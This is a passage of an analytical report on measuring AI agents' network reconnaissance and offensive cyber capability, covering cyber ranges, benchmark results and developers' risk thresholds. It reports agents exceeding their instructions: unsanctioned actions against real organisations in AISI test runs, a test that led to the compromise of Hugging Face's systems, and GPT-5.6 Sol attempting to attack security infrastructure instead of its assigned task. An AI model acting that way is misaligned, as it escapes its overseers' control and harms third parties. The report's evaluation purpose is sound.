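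A much larger share of the agents' submissions were false positives. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 2 were invalid (3%), compared with 7 of the 22 from ARTEMIS (32%) and 7 of the 19 from the existing agents (37%). In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. Claude had made the same kind of mistake in the espionage campaign.

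All the professionals started by scanning the network, so scanning did not distinguish the stronger ones from the weaker. The best followed up the results by hand, while weaker ones relied too heavily on their tools. The existing agents had a similar weakness, mostly submitting what a scanner would report, sometimes with one further step. They would probably have done well on a test that stopped at scanning, and a warning based on that test would have been a false alarm.

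The winner had done significant reconnaissance on the university's public systems before getting access to the test machine. Lin's team think this sped up the later work, though the winner may also just have been the best tester.

ARTEMIS was better than people at following up several leads at once. It started a new agent whenever a scan found something interesting, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on. On one system it reported minor flaws and missed a serious one that 80% of the professionals found, partly because it had trouble with graphical interfaces.

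To find out why ARTEMIS had missed certain weaknesses, Lin and colleagues had the GPT-5 version look for four that people had found. They gave it one attempt at each of five levels of help, from detailed hints down to only the name of the machine. According to the results table, it found three of the four with the most detailed hints and one with just the name. The paper's text gives a different result for one weakness, which would change those counts to four and zero. In both versions, ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once, and the researchers conclude that its bottleneck was recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

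That supports measuring the more demanding kind of reconnaissance, in which an agent judges what is worth attacking. However, four weaknesses is a very small sample, and the researchers chose them because ARTEMIS had overlooked them, so they were more likely to be hard to notice than hard to exploit. A detailed hint may also help an agent exploit a weakness as well as find it, as may have happened in the earlier experiments that gave agents descriptions of flaws.

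The results for GPT-5 also show that puzzle scores can be a poor guide to performance on a real network. On *Cybench*, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin's team attributed to chance. On the university network, it scored nearly three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent. Some of that gap arose because CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for all ten hours that counted. Each agent was run only once, so chance may also have contributed.

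The university's IT staff knew about the tests and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores probably overstate what the agents could do against active defenders.

### When defenders have the same skill

AISI and the university both improved their security by fixing what the agents found. Other defenders have done the same on a larger scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, British officials used advanced models to search the public code of nine government departments.

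This makes false alarms harder to define. The model that found the five-step path in AISI's platform could have found it for a criminal, so a warning about its ability would be correct even if only defenders ever used the model, though the same warning might be wrong as a prediction of harm. A developer who withdrew the model in response would also take it away from the people using it to fix their systems.

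The problem is worse for alarms based on what users do. Suppose that one in a hundred users who ask a model to map a network is an attacker. An alarm that flagged every such request would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Anthropic deals with this partly by checking who the users are. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now routes riskier requests that could serve either attack or defence through a verification programme for security professionals.

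### Exploring without being asked

In all of these cases, people had told the agents to explore. Two disclosures in 2026 concerned agents that went further than their instructions. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the compromise of Hugging Face's systems. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, with no evidence of resulting harm.

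The testers had turned off some safeguards in both cases. OpenAI explains that evaluators do this to measure a model's underlying capability, and that the results do not show how the model ordinarily behaves. The rate in AISI's runs therefore can't be applied to everyday use.

A reconnaissance score alone would not have predicted either incident. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants, and that a model can break rules without being capable of much harm. Two models with the same reconnaissance score could differ greatly in how readily they explore systems unrelated to their task.

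An evaluator could measure an agent's inclination to explore by giving it a task it can finish without exploring, leaving a simulated network within reach, and recording whether it explores anyway. A reconnaissance test can't reveal this inclination because the agent is following an instruction to explore.

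## 2026: AI agents complete whole attacks in test networks

In the cases from real networks, people often decided when an agent should stop exploring and start attacking. In a cyber range, evaluators can leave that decision to the agent and record how far it gets. A model first completed an attack in one of AISI's ranges in April 2026; earlier tests could show only where attacks failed. By December, two models had also broken into a much better defended network, which AISI had built to remain a useful test as models improved.

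### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview and the other recent models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance.

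The attack in The Last Ones begins with the intruder already inside the network, so the opening reconnaissance is what MITRE calls Discovery. The exercise does not test whether a model can study a company from outside and find a way in.

Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average, so it probably got through the opening reconnaissance in most attempts. If so, both Claude models would have passed a test of network mapping alone, although one never took over the network and the other did so 30% of the time.

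The averages don't show the step at which each attempt ended, but they suggest that most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it finished. If a finished attempt counts as 32 steps, those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed in total. Its seven failed attempts then averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model's average.

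This would make sense if a few difficult steps stopped most attempts, and if those steps came well after the opening. A simple calculation points weakly in the same direction. Suppose every step is equally hard, and a model that reaches a step completes it with probability q. Then:

average steps completed = q + q^2 + ... + q^32

chance of finishing = q^32

An average of 16 steps implies a q of about 0.953, and a model with that q would finish about 21% of its attempts. An average of 22 steps implies a q of about 0.976, which would give 46%. The two models finished 0% and 30%. Both rates are lower than they would be if every step were equally hard, which is what one would expect if the later steps were harder. But ten attempts per model are too few to rule out bad luck, and an average of 18 steps could include some failures near the start and others near the end.

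As in the chain model, small gains at each step compound, so raising q from 0.953 to 0.976 more than doubles the chance of finishing.

The weaker models' progress also depended on their token budgets. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens per attempt, a tenth of what the newest models had, and found that models kept progressing as their budgets grew. An agent that spends most of its tokens exploring may run out before showing whether it can do the later steps. Its record would look like good reconnaissance followed by failure at everything else, even if it only needed more tokens.

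### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections and did not complete it, so AISI cautions that the failure does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

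The first version had already taken over a whole company network in The Last Ones, so it is a little surprising that it struggled with ordinary IT. A model's result on one range is evidently a poor guide to its result on another, and the same is probably true of a reconnaissance score from a single network. To rely on such a score, an evaluator would need to test the agent on several networks that differ in layout and in what the agent has to notice.

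### How quickly the time for a warning is shrinking

AISI also tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

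The doubling time limits how much warning any indicator of this kind can give. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when a model can finish tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers dangerous. The dangerous level is then two doublings away, so the developer would have 16 months to prepare under the older estimate and a little over 9 under the newer one.

The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust to leaving out any single model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Its weak point is the long tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them. For most tasks in the set, the length is an expert's estimate rather than a measured time.

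The test is also close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a task length. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the test can't measure how well the newest models would do on longer ones.

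AISI calculates a single figure from all the tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, so the trend can't show whether reconnaissance improves before the other skills. AISI also compares its estimate with results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks models can finish, and calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. The two rates are close enough that a programming benchmark might give much the same warning as a cybersecurity test. But a programming benchmark could miss a model that is unusually good at attacks for its general ability, which is the kind a developer would most want to catch.

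### Zero Energy

Both of the older ranges had weak defences, and the designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for models to find. An agent in such a range can assume that a way in exists. It cannot assume this in AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The work took five months. The builders considered how an attacker might approach the network, and experts reviewed its security. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route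 that nobody had put there on purpose.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most of the headlines were about that attempt, but the model's median time was almost three times as long. A typical attempt cost between $10 and $11 per hour with either model, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

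Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network took five months to build. Coverage had also given the mistaken impression that people needed those five months to do what the model did in five hours. Nobody has published a comparison with human attackers on this network, so the results don't show how much faster than people the models were.

The models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before, and described it as "original and experimental security research". The description also fits the most demanding kind of reconnaissance, in which the agent has to work out what to look for as well as where to look.

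In a network without a planted route, it is hard to measure reconnaissance separately as an early warning sign, because an agent that tests a possible weakness is both gathering information and starting to attack. In The Last Ones, the designers knew the 32 steps in advance and could count them. Without such a list, an evaluator who wanted a separate reconnaissance score would have to decide afterwards which of the agent's discoveries had mattered, and these might differ between successful attempts.

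The design also makes a model's failure hard to interpret. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. The other two models' successes showed that a way in existed. A developer who uses an open-ended test as an early warning will usually lack such evidence, because it will be testing models before any model can succeed.

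Both Astra models succeeded on the range the first time AISI used it, so success alone no longer distinguishes them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models still differ in time and cost, and future tests may have to rely more on such measures. If every agent passes a reconnaissance test, testers could similarly record how many hours or tokens each one needs to find the part of a network that matters.

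### What Zero Energy did not test

A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that, in AISI's view, they effectively started with a foothold in the network. So this range, like The Last Ones, did not test reconnaissance from outside. Once inside, the models could explore an unfamiliar network and find a route through it.

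AISI plans to correct this in the next version, which will have one starting point outside the network and another with an existing foothold inside it. If a model succeeds from the inside but not from the outside, the first break-in is probably what stops it. AISI would still need to look at the attempts to tell whether the model failed to find an entrance or found one and failed to use it.

The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but also leaves an attacker less to search. The second effect matters more for reconnaissance, because finding the important machine is easier among a few dozen than among the 8,000 on the university network where Lin and colleagues tested their agents.

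AISI also ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results measure underlying capability, as did the earlier tests with safeguards off. Developers need to know this capability because safeguards can fail and someone may steal the model. AISI expects that the models can probably do more than these results show. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help and extra checks on anyone who wants broader access.

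The test supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. But AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so it is difficult to place the three models on one scale. GPT-5.6 Sol could have been close to success or far from it.

### Where GPT-5.6 Sol fell short

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero could mean that it found no route through Zero Energy, or that it found one and could not follow it. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The best evidence about what the model lacked comes from Irregular, which tested it and GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI.

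Irregular uses three sets of tests. Its Atomic Challenges are short tasks with one objective each, divided into network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. Network attack simulation is the closest of these categories to a reconnaissance test because it includes mapping networks, although it also covers firewalls and file servers. CyScenarioBench uses long scenarios in which the model must plan an attack, carry it through several stages and recover from mistakes. FrontierCyber gives the model an objective on real, current software or hardware, without planting a weakness or telling the model where to look.

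Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved all 22 short tasks at least once. Irregular concluded that the model was competent at reconnaissance and initial exploitation but unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. The model had difficulty coordinating an attack and staying hidden, and it did worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions.

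If the same thing happened in Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol could map the network but could not use what it learned to complete an attack. This inference is plausible but indirect, because mapping a small network in a short exercise is much easier than noticing an unplanned weakness in a carefully designed one, and Irregular's short tasks may have tested only the easier skill.

### Short tasks and long scenarios

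Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once but more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate on long scenarios. The model seems to have become worse at the individual steps of an attack but much better at carrying out whole attacks.

The two reports differ too much to support that reading. The number of long scenarios fell from 11 to 10, and FrontierCyber grew from 197 challenges to 226. Both reports include 22 short tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol's averages on them are lower in the second: 94% instead of 98% for network attack simulation, 85% instead of 91% for vulnerability research and exploitation, and 51% instead of 56% for evasion. Irregular may have changed the tasks or the setup, or the scores may have dropped by chance. The safest comparison uses only the figures that the second report gives for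 both models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two of the three groups of short tasks. Both of the tasks it never solved must therefore have been in the third group, evasion, so they are not evidence of a decline in reconnaissance.

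There is little evidence that reconnaissance improved either. The score for network attack simulation rose by six points, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score had differed by four points between the two reports, and the older GPT-5.5 had already scored 100% in the first report. A developer who watched only this score would have seen three models in a row near the top of the scale, and no sign that the last would be about twice as successful at long attacks.

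On long scenarios, GPT-6 Astra handled more kinds of attack than GPT-5.6 Sol and was more reliable at those it could complete. In the first report, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once and averaged a 28% success rate across all 11. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 and averaged 59%. Assuming each model had the same number of attempts at every scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the scenarios it solved at least once, and GPT-6 Astra about 66%. The comparison is approximate because the sets of scenarios differ.

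It would be natural to conclude that the separate skills had stopped mattering and that the improvement came from planning and coordination. Irregular's description of GPT-5.6 Sol's weaknesses supports this, and so does Anthropic's finding that the number of techniques an attacker used said little about how dangerous the attacker was. But the chain model allows another explanation. Suppose that a long scenario requires several rounds, each consisting of one piece of network exploration and one exploit, and that both are as hard as the short tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol would then get through a round with probability:

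0.94 × 0.85 ≈ 0.80

GPT-6 Astra would never fail. It would succeed about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol after three rounds, and about two and a half times as often after four. The actual ratio was 2.2, so small gains on short tasks could explain the whole relative improvement without any change in planning.

That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-6 Astra would then have finished every scenario instead of 59%. The scenarios must require something that those two groups of short tasks don't measure, such as coordination, evasion or harder versions of the same skills. Still, the calculation shows why a flat score near the maximum is weak evidence that reconnaissance has stopped improving. An agent that succeeds at 98% of its exploration steps completes thirty in a row about 55% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.5% does so about 86% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly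 850 single-step attempts by each agent to tell them apart reliably.

### Tests without hints

The open-ended tests distinguished the two models much better. On FrontierCyber, the share of challenges solved rose from 15% to 38%, and only GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. In both tests, the agent has to decide for itself where a system might be weak.

GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of this judgement. In one FrontierCyber challenge, it inspected the public development history of the software it was attacking and noticed a fix that the maintainers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It recognised that the installed version might still have the flaw, and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. Irregular uses the case to warn how little time defenders may have to install updates. A mapping test would miss this kind of reconnaissance, because the model's advantage came from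 understanding what the fix meant.

FrontierCyber, like the Detect task of *BountyBench*, gives a model no credit for finding a flaw it can't exploit. GPT-6 Astra's better score could therefore come from finding more flaws, exploiting more of those it found, or both. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified, so at least part of the gain probably came from finding more flaws.

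GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy than on those it had predicted would be harder. This also complicates the 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues to track models as they progress from easy tasks to hard ones.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
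| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Mastery of the easy challenges would have been the wrong signal for a developer to wait for before worrying about GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on the hard ones. Only the results at the top level matched the prediction, and Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy network was better defended than AISI's earlier ranges, but "hardened" can evidently refer to widely varying defences.

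### How much warning there was

GPT-5.5 scored 100% on Irregular's network attack simulation and finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the danger is an agent that can take over a small, weakly defended network, an alarm set off by that perfect score would have come too late, because GPT-5.5 could already do this. An earlier model may have reached a similar score, and the alarm would then have come sooner.

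If the danger is an agent that can break into a better defended network with no planted route, the same alarm would have come in time. GPT-5.6 Sol followed GPT-5.5 and failed Zero Energy, so at least one model passed the reconnaissance test without being able to complete this attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded, so models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed one in less than about four months.

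GPT-3.5 already did well at basic scanning in a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, more than two years before any model finished The Last Ones. Basic scanning therefore gave a much earlier warning, but every major model released in between would also have triggered it.

### The missing defenders

In AISI's earlier ranges, a model could explore without being penalized for actions that would set off a security alert, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Zero Energy added automated controls but still had nobody to notice the intruder and shut it out.

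This probably overstates agents' skill at reconnaissance more than most of their other skills, because an agent exploring a network contacts many parts of it, and a defender could notice any of those contacts. In one of the mock battles that RAND studied, the attack failed after the defenders destroyed the scouts and moved their own positions. A security team could similarly disconnect a machine or change the passwords while the agent was still relying on what it had found earlier.

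Evasion is also the only skill in Irregular's short tasks on which the two models scored about the same, at 51% and 52%. If completing an attack also required success at one such evasion task, independent of everything else, GPT-6 Astra's 59% success rate on long scenarios would fall to about 31%, or to about 8% with three such tasks. These figures are illustrative, since the scenarios may already require some evasion and defenders vary enormously. They suggest that staying hidden could be the bottleneck against an alert security team. In that case, an agent's reconnaissance should count as good only if the agent can finish mapping the network before anyone notices.

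## Late 2026: should reconnaissance be tracked separately?

AISI and Irregular can measure what a model does, but the company that built it usually decides whether a result should delay a release. Leading developers set thresholds for this in advance, each describing an ability that the company must respond to, for example by adding safeguards. Almost none of the published cyber thresholds mention reconnaissance.

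### What developers track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

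A model needs reconnaissance to attack an unfamiliar network, but it can reach Critical by finding and exploiting flaws in software that someone else has chosen. OpenAI's published evidence on GPT-6 Astra was about finding and exploiting flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into exploits. On a newer set of 20 flaws, it also found and used two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI does not mention any test of mapping an unfamiliar network.

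The decision came late in the model's development. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it released the model 27 days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). In between, it delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards. A warning a few months earlier would have let OpenAI do more to strengthen safeguards before the model had the ability.

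OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It has three cyber tiers, and the top two closely follow High and Critical. Reconnaissance does not appear in any of the tiers or in OpenAI's description of cyber offence as a risk, which gives automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling as examples. Reconnaissance might count as part of operational use, but OpenAI would not have to report on it separately.

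The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the thresholds of six members. Anthropic's covers models that can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, including large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Google's "Cyber uplift level 1" covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Neither threshold mentions reconnaissance, although an intruder would need it for many of the attacks they cover. The newest documents in the Forum's appendix date from 2025, so some of the thresholds may have changed.

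Google gives reconnaissance a larger role in testing than in its threshold, because the benchmark Flynn and colleagues announced includes it. In 2024, Google DeepMind was also exploring policies for alerting relevant bodies when a model met its evaluation thresholds, according to Pistillo and Stix. Such an alert could use a reconnaissance score, but the threshold doesn't require one.

Microsoft comes closest to using reconnaissance as a threshold. Its "Low" level describes a model that can help gather public information about cyber threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At "Medium", a model can partly automate tasks such as identifying generic targets and planning, but not execution. These levels place information gathering before attacking, but they are easy to reach. Most current models could collect public information, so reaching Low is almost no evidence of how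 close a model is to High.

The Forum also advises developers on threat modelling, or working out how an attacker might use a model to cause harm. It says developers should lay out the steps of an attack, find those where AI help would be necessary or especially valuable, and test the model on those steps. Reconnaissance is one of the Forum's six areas of testing. Attack planning, one of its five bottleneck tasks, includes collecting information on particular targets. The Forum recommends judging all the test results together because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

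| Organisation | What the thresholds or advice cover | Place of reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | Absent |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial help with high-impact attacks | Absent from the threshold, one component of testing |
| Anthropic | Sophisticated, destructive attacks | Absent |
| Amazon | Helping moderately skilled people find and exploit new flaws | Absent |
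| Meta | Compromising a well-defended company network, exploiting new flaws, large-scale fraud | Absent |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from gathering information to attacking hardened targets | Partly covered by Low and Medium |
| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six areas of testing and five bottleneck tasks | One component among several |

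### Precursory capabilities as tripwires

Pistillo and Stix propose that developers agree on a red line for each dangerous ability, meaning a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would then sort the simpler skills that ability depends on, called precursory capabilities, into zones by how close each is to the red line. A precursor would work as a tripwire, because detecting it would oblige the developer to act before the model reached the red line.

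The developer's main duty would be to report the precursor early to a government AI safety institute. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved through the zones, classifying it if necessary, and would exchange it with institutes in other countries that could keep it secure.

Pistillo and Stix want companies to stop disclosing risks late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its system card, the document describing the model's abilities and risks, until 8 August. Pistillo and Stix reviewed voluntary agreements between companies and governments and found that none required disclosure before release.

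A developer could use the five levels in *SoK* to apply the scheme to reconnaissance. Listing a network's machines would belong in the zone furthest from the red line, and ranking the likely, high-impact lines of attack much closer to it. Nearly every current model would already be in the outer zone, so the tripwire would have to be at one of the higher levels, where evaluators have the least data.

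How accurate a tripwire needs to be depends on what it sets off. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if:

chance the alarm is right × benefit of responding to a real danger > cost of responding

In the invented example of twenty models, mapping a small network set off eighteen alarms, of which three were right. At that rate, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a correct one is more than six times the cost of each response. A confidential report to an institute takes a few days of staff time and would easily pass this test. Stronger responses are less likely to pass. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and pausing training costs more still. A reconnaissance score might therefore be accurate enough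 to justify a report but not a pause.

OpenAI already uses something similar for AI self-improvement. Its Critical threshold for that risk has a "leading indicator" (an AI agent better than any human research scientist) and a "lagging indicator" (a sustained fivefold acceleration in the development of new models). OpenAI gives no leading indicator for cybersecurity, but it separately tracks long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more on Irregular's long scenarios than on its network attack simulation, so long-range autonomy may be a better leading indicator than reconnaissance.

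### The case for tracking it

An agent can't attack an unfamiliar network without reconnaissance. Existing tests may undervalue this skill because capture-the-flag exercises give the model a specific objective, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. By contrast, nobody had instructed the agents that compromised Hugging Face to attack that company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They presumably had to learn about its systems as they went.

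But a reconnaissance score would not have shown which models were likely to do this. OpenAI later used the incident to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Irregular's network attack simulation, so ranking the two models by that score would have put them in the wrong order for this risk.

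Another argument for tracking reconnaissance separately is that few published studies score it on its own, so a developer could learn something by measuring it. This argument is an inference from the research record, and evaluators may have neglected reconnaissance because other skills matter more. Google and Irregular both include it in their private tests, so some developers probably know more about it than they have published.

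Testers can also measure reconnaissance without asking an agent to build exploits. This too is an inference, but the approach has some practical appeal after the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test of exploit building. A university or small institute could run a mapping test more easily than an exploit-building test, and evaluators could share the method with less risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

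The advantage is smaller for the more informative tests. An agent has to probe a weakness to confirm that it is real, and in Zero Energy this probing was already the beginning of the attack. A mapping test would also need strong isolation, because an agent that explores well might escape the test network.

The argument with the clearest link to harm is that automated reconnaissance lets one attacker reach more targets. The Forum argues more broadly that fully autonomous systems could work on many targets at once without being limited by their operators' expertise. Google's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of automating reconnaissance alone. Reconnaissance took about 19% of the effort in the attacks that Rodriguez and colleagues studied, so an AI that did all of it would let a team carry out about 23% more attacks for the same effort (1 ÷ 0.81).

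That is a modest increase, but it grows as AI takes over the other steps. Suppose AI has cut all the other work to a tenth. An attack that once took 100 days of effort then takes 27.1, of which 19 are reconnaissance. Automating the reconnaissance leaves 8.1 days, so the team can carry out more than three times as many attacks. Automating reconnaissance could therefore have little effect on scale until models are strong at exploitation, when the effect could become large.

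Supporters of the current thresholds can reply that the thresholds already cover this case. OpenAI's High threshold applies to any model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and automating whole attacks is only one example. If reconnaissance became the bottleneck, a model that removed that bottleneck would arguably qualify. OpenAI would still need a test that could detect the change, which is a reason to measure reconnaissance but not to give it a separate threshold.

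### The case against tracking it

Models may already be too good at reconnaissance for a score to be useful. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 100% on Irregular's network attack simulation. Scores on other cyber tests have risen quickly too. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, with a newer model.

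Saturation is a problem with particular tests, though, and exploit-building tests have it too. When GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on the exploit test, OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI kept measuring exploitation, using a new test built from recent flaws. Evaluators could do the same for reconnaissance, using larger networks with no planted weakness. Tests can still be built with room for improvement, since GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones on Irregular's open-ended FrontierCyber test.

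Another objection is that defenders use reconnaissance every day, as AISI did on its own platform, and would lose some of the models' help if a high score triggered restrictions. Such restrictions could resemble those on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work.

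However, an evaluator could report a high reconnaissance score without recommending any restriction. CSIS recommends that an evaluation record both the bottleneck a model removes for an attacker and whether the same ability may strengthen defence. The objection is much stronger against a threshold, because a threshold is meant to make the developer act.

CSIS also compares the resources an attacker already has to the lower rungs of a ladder, and AI to something that can supply missing rungs. A state agency with skilled staff may already be able to map almost any network, so a model that maps networks mostly saves it time. The same model adds a rung for a beginner, who still can't reach the goal if the rungs for exploitation are missing. A single score can't show this difference, so an evaluator would have to compare what different kinds of attackers could do with and without the model.

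A developer might also argue, based on an inference from the 2026 ranges, that reconnaissance scores are unnecessary now that AISI can test whole attacks. A completed attack is better evidence of danger than any reconnaissance score. But it gives no lead time, and failed attempts, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in Zero Energy, show little about how close a model came to succeeding.

A failed attempt also does not prove that a model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do, because better tools or prompts could bring out more. Both points apply to reconnaissance tests, so adding such a test does not remove this uncertainty.

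A developer that wants early warning from part of an attack could track exploit building instead of reconnaissance, because it is more directly linked to harm. OpenAI based its Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra on the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, and published the rating about three months before AISI announced that the model could break into Zero Energy.

### Is reconnaissance just general skill?

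The hardest objection to answer is that a reconnaissance score may only reflect a model's general ability. Statisticians call a quantity that affects many scores at once a common factor.

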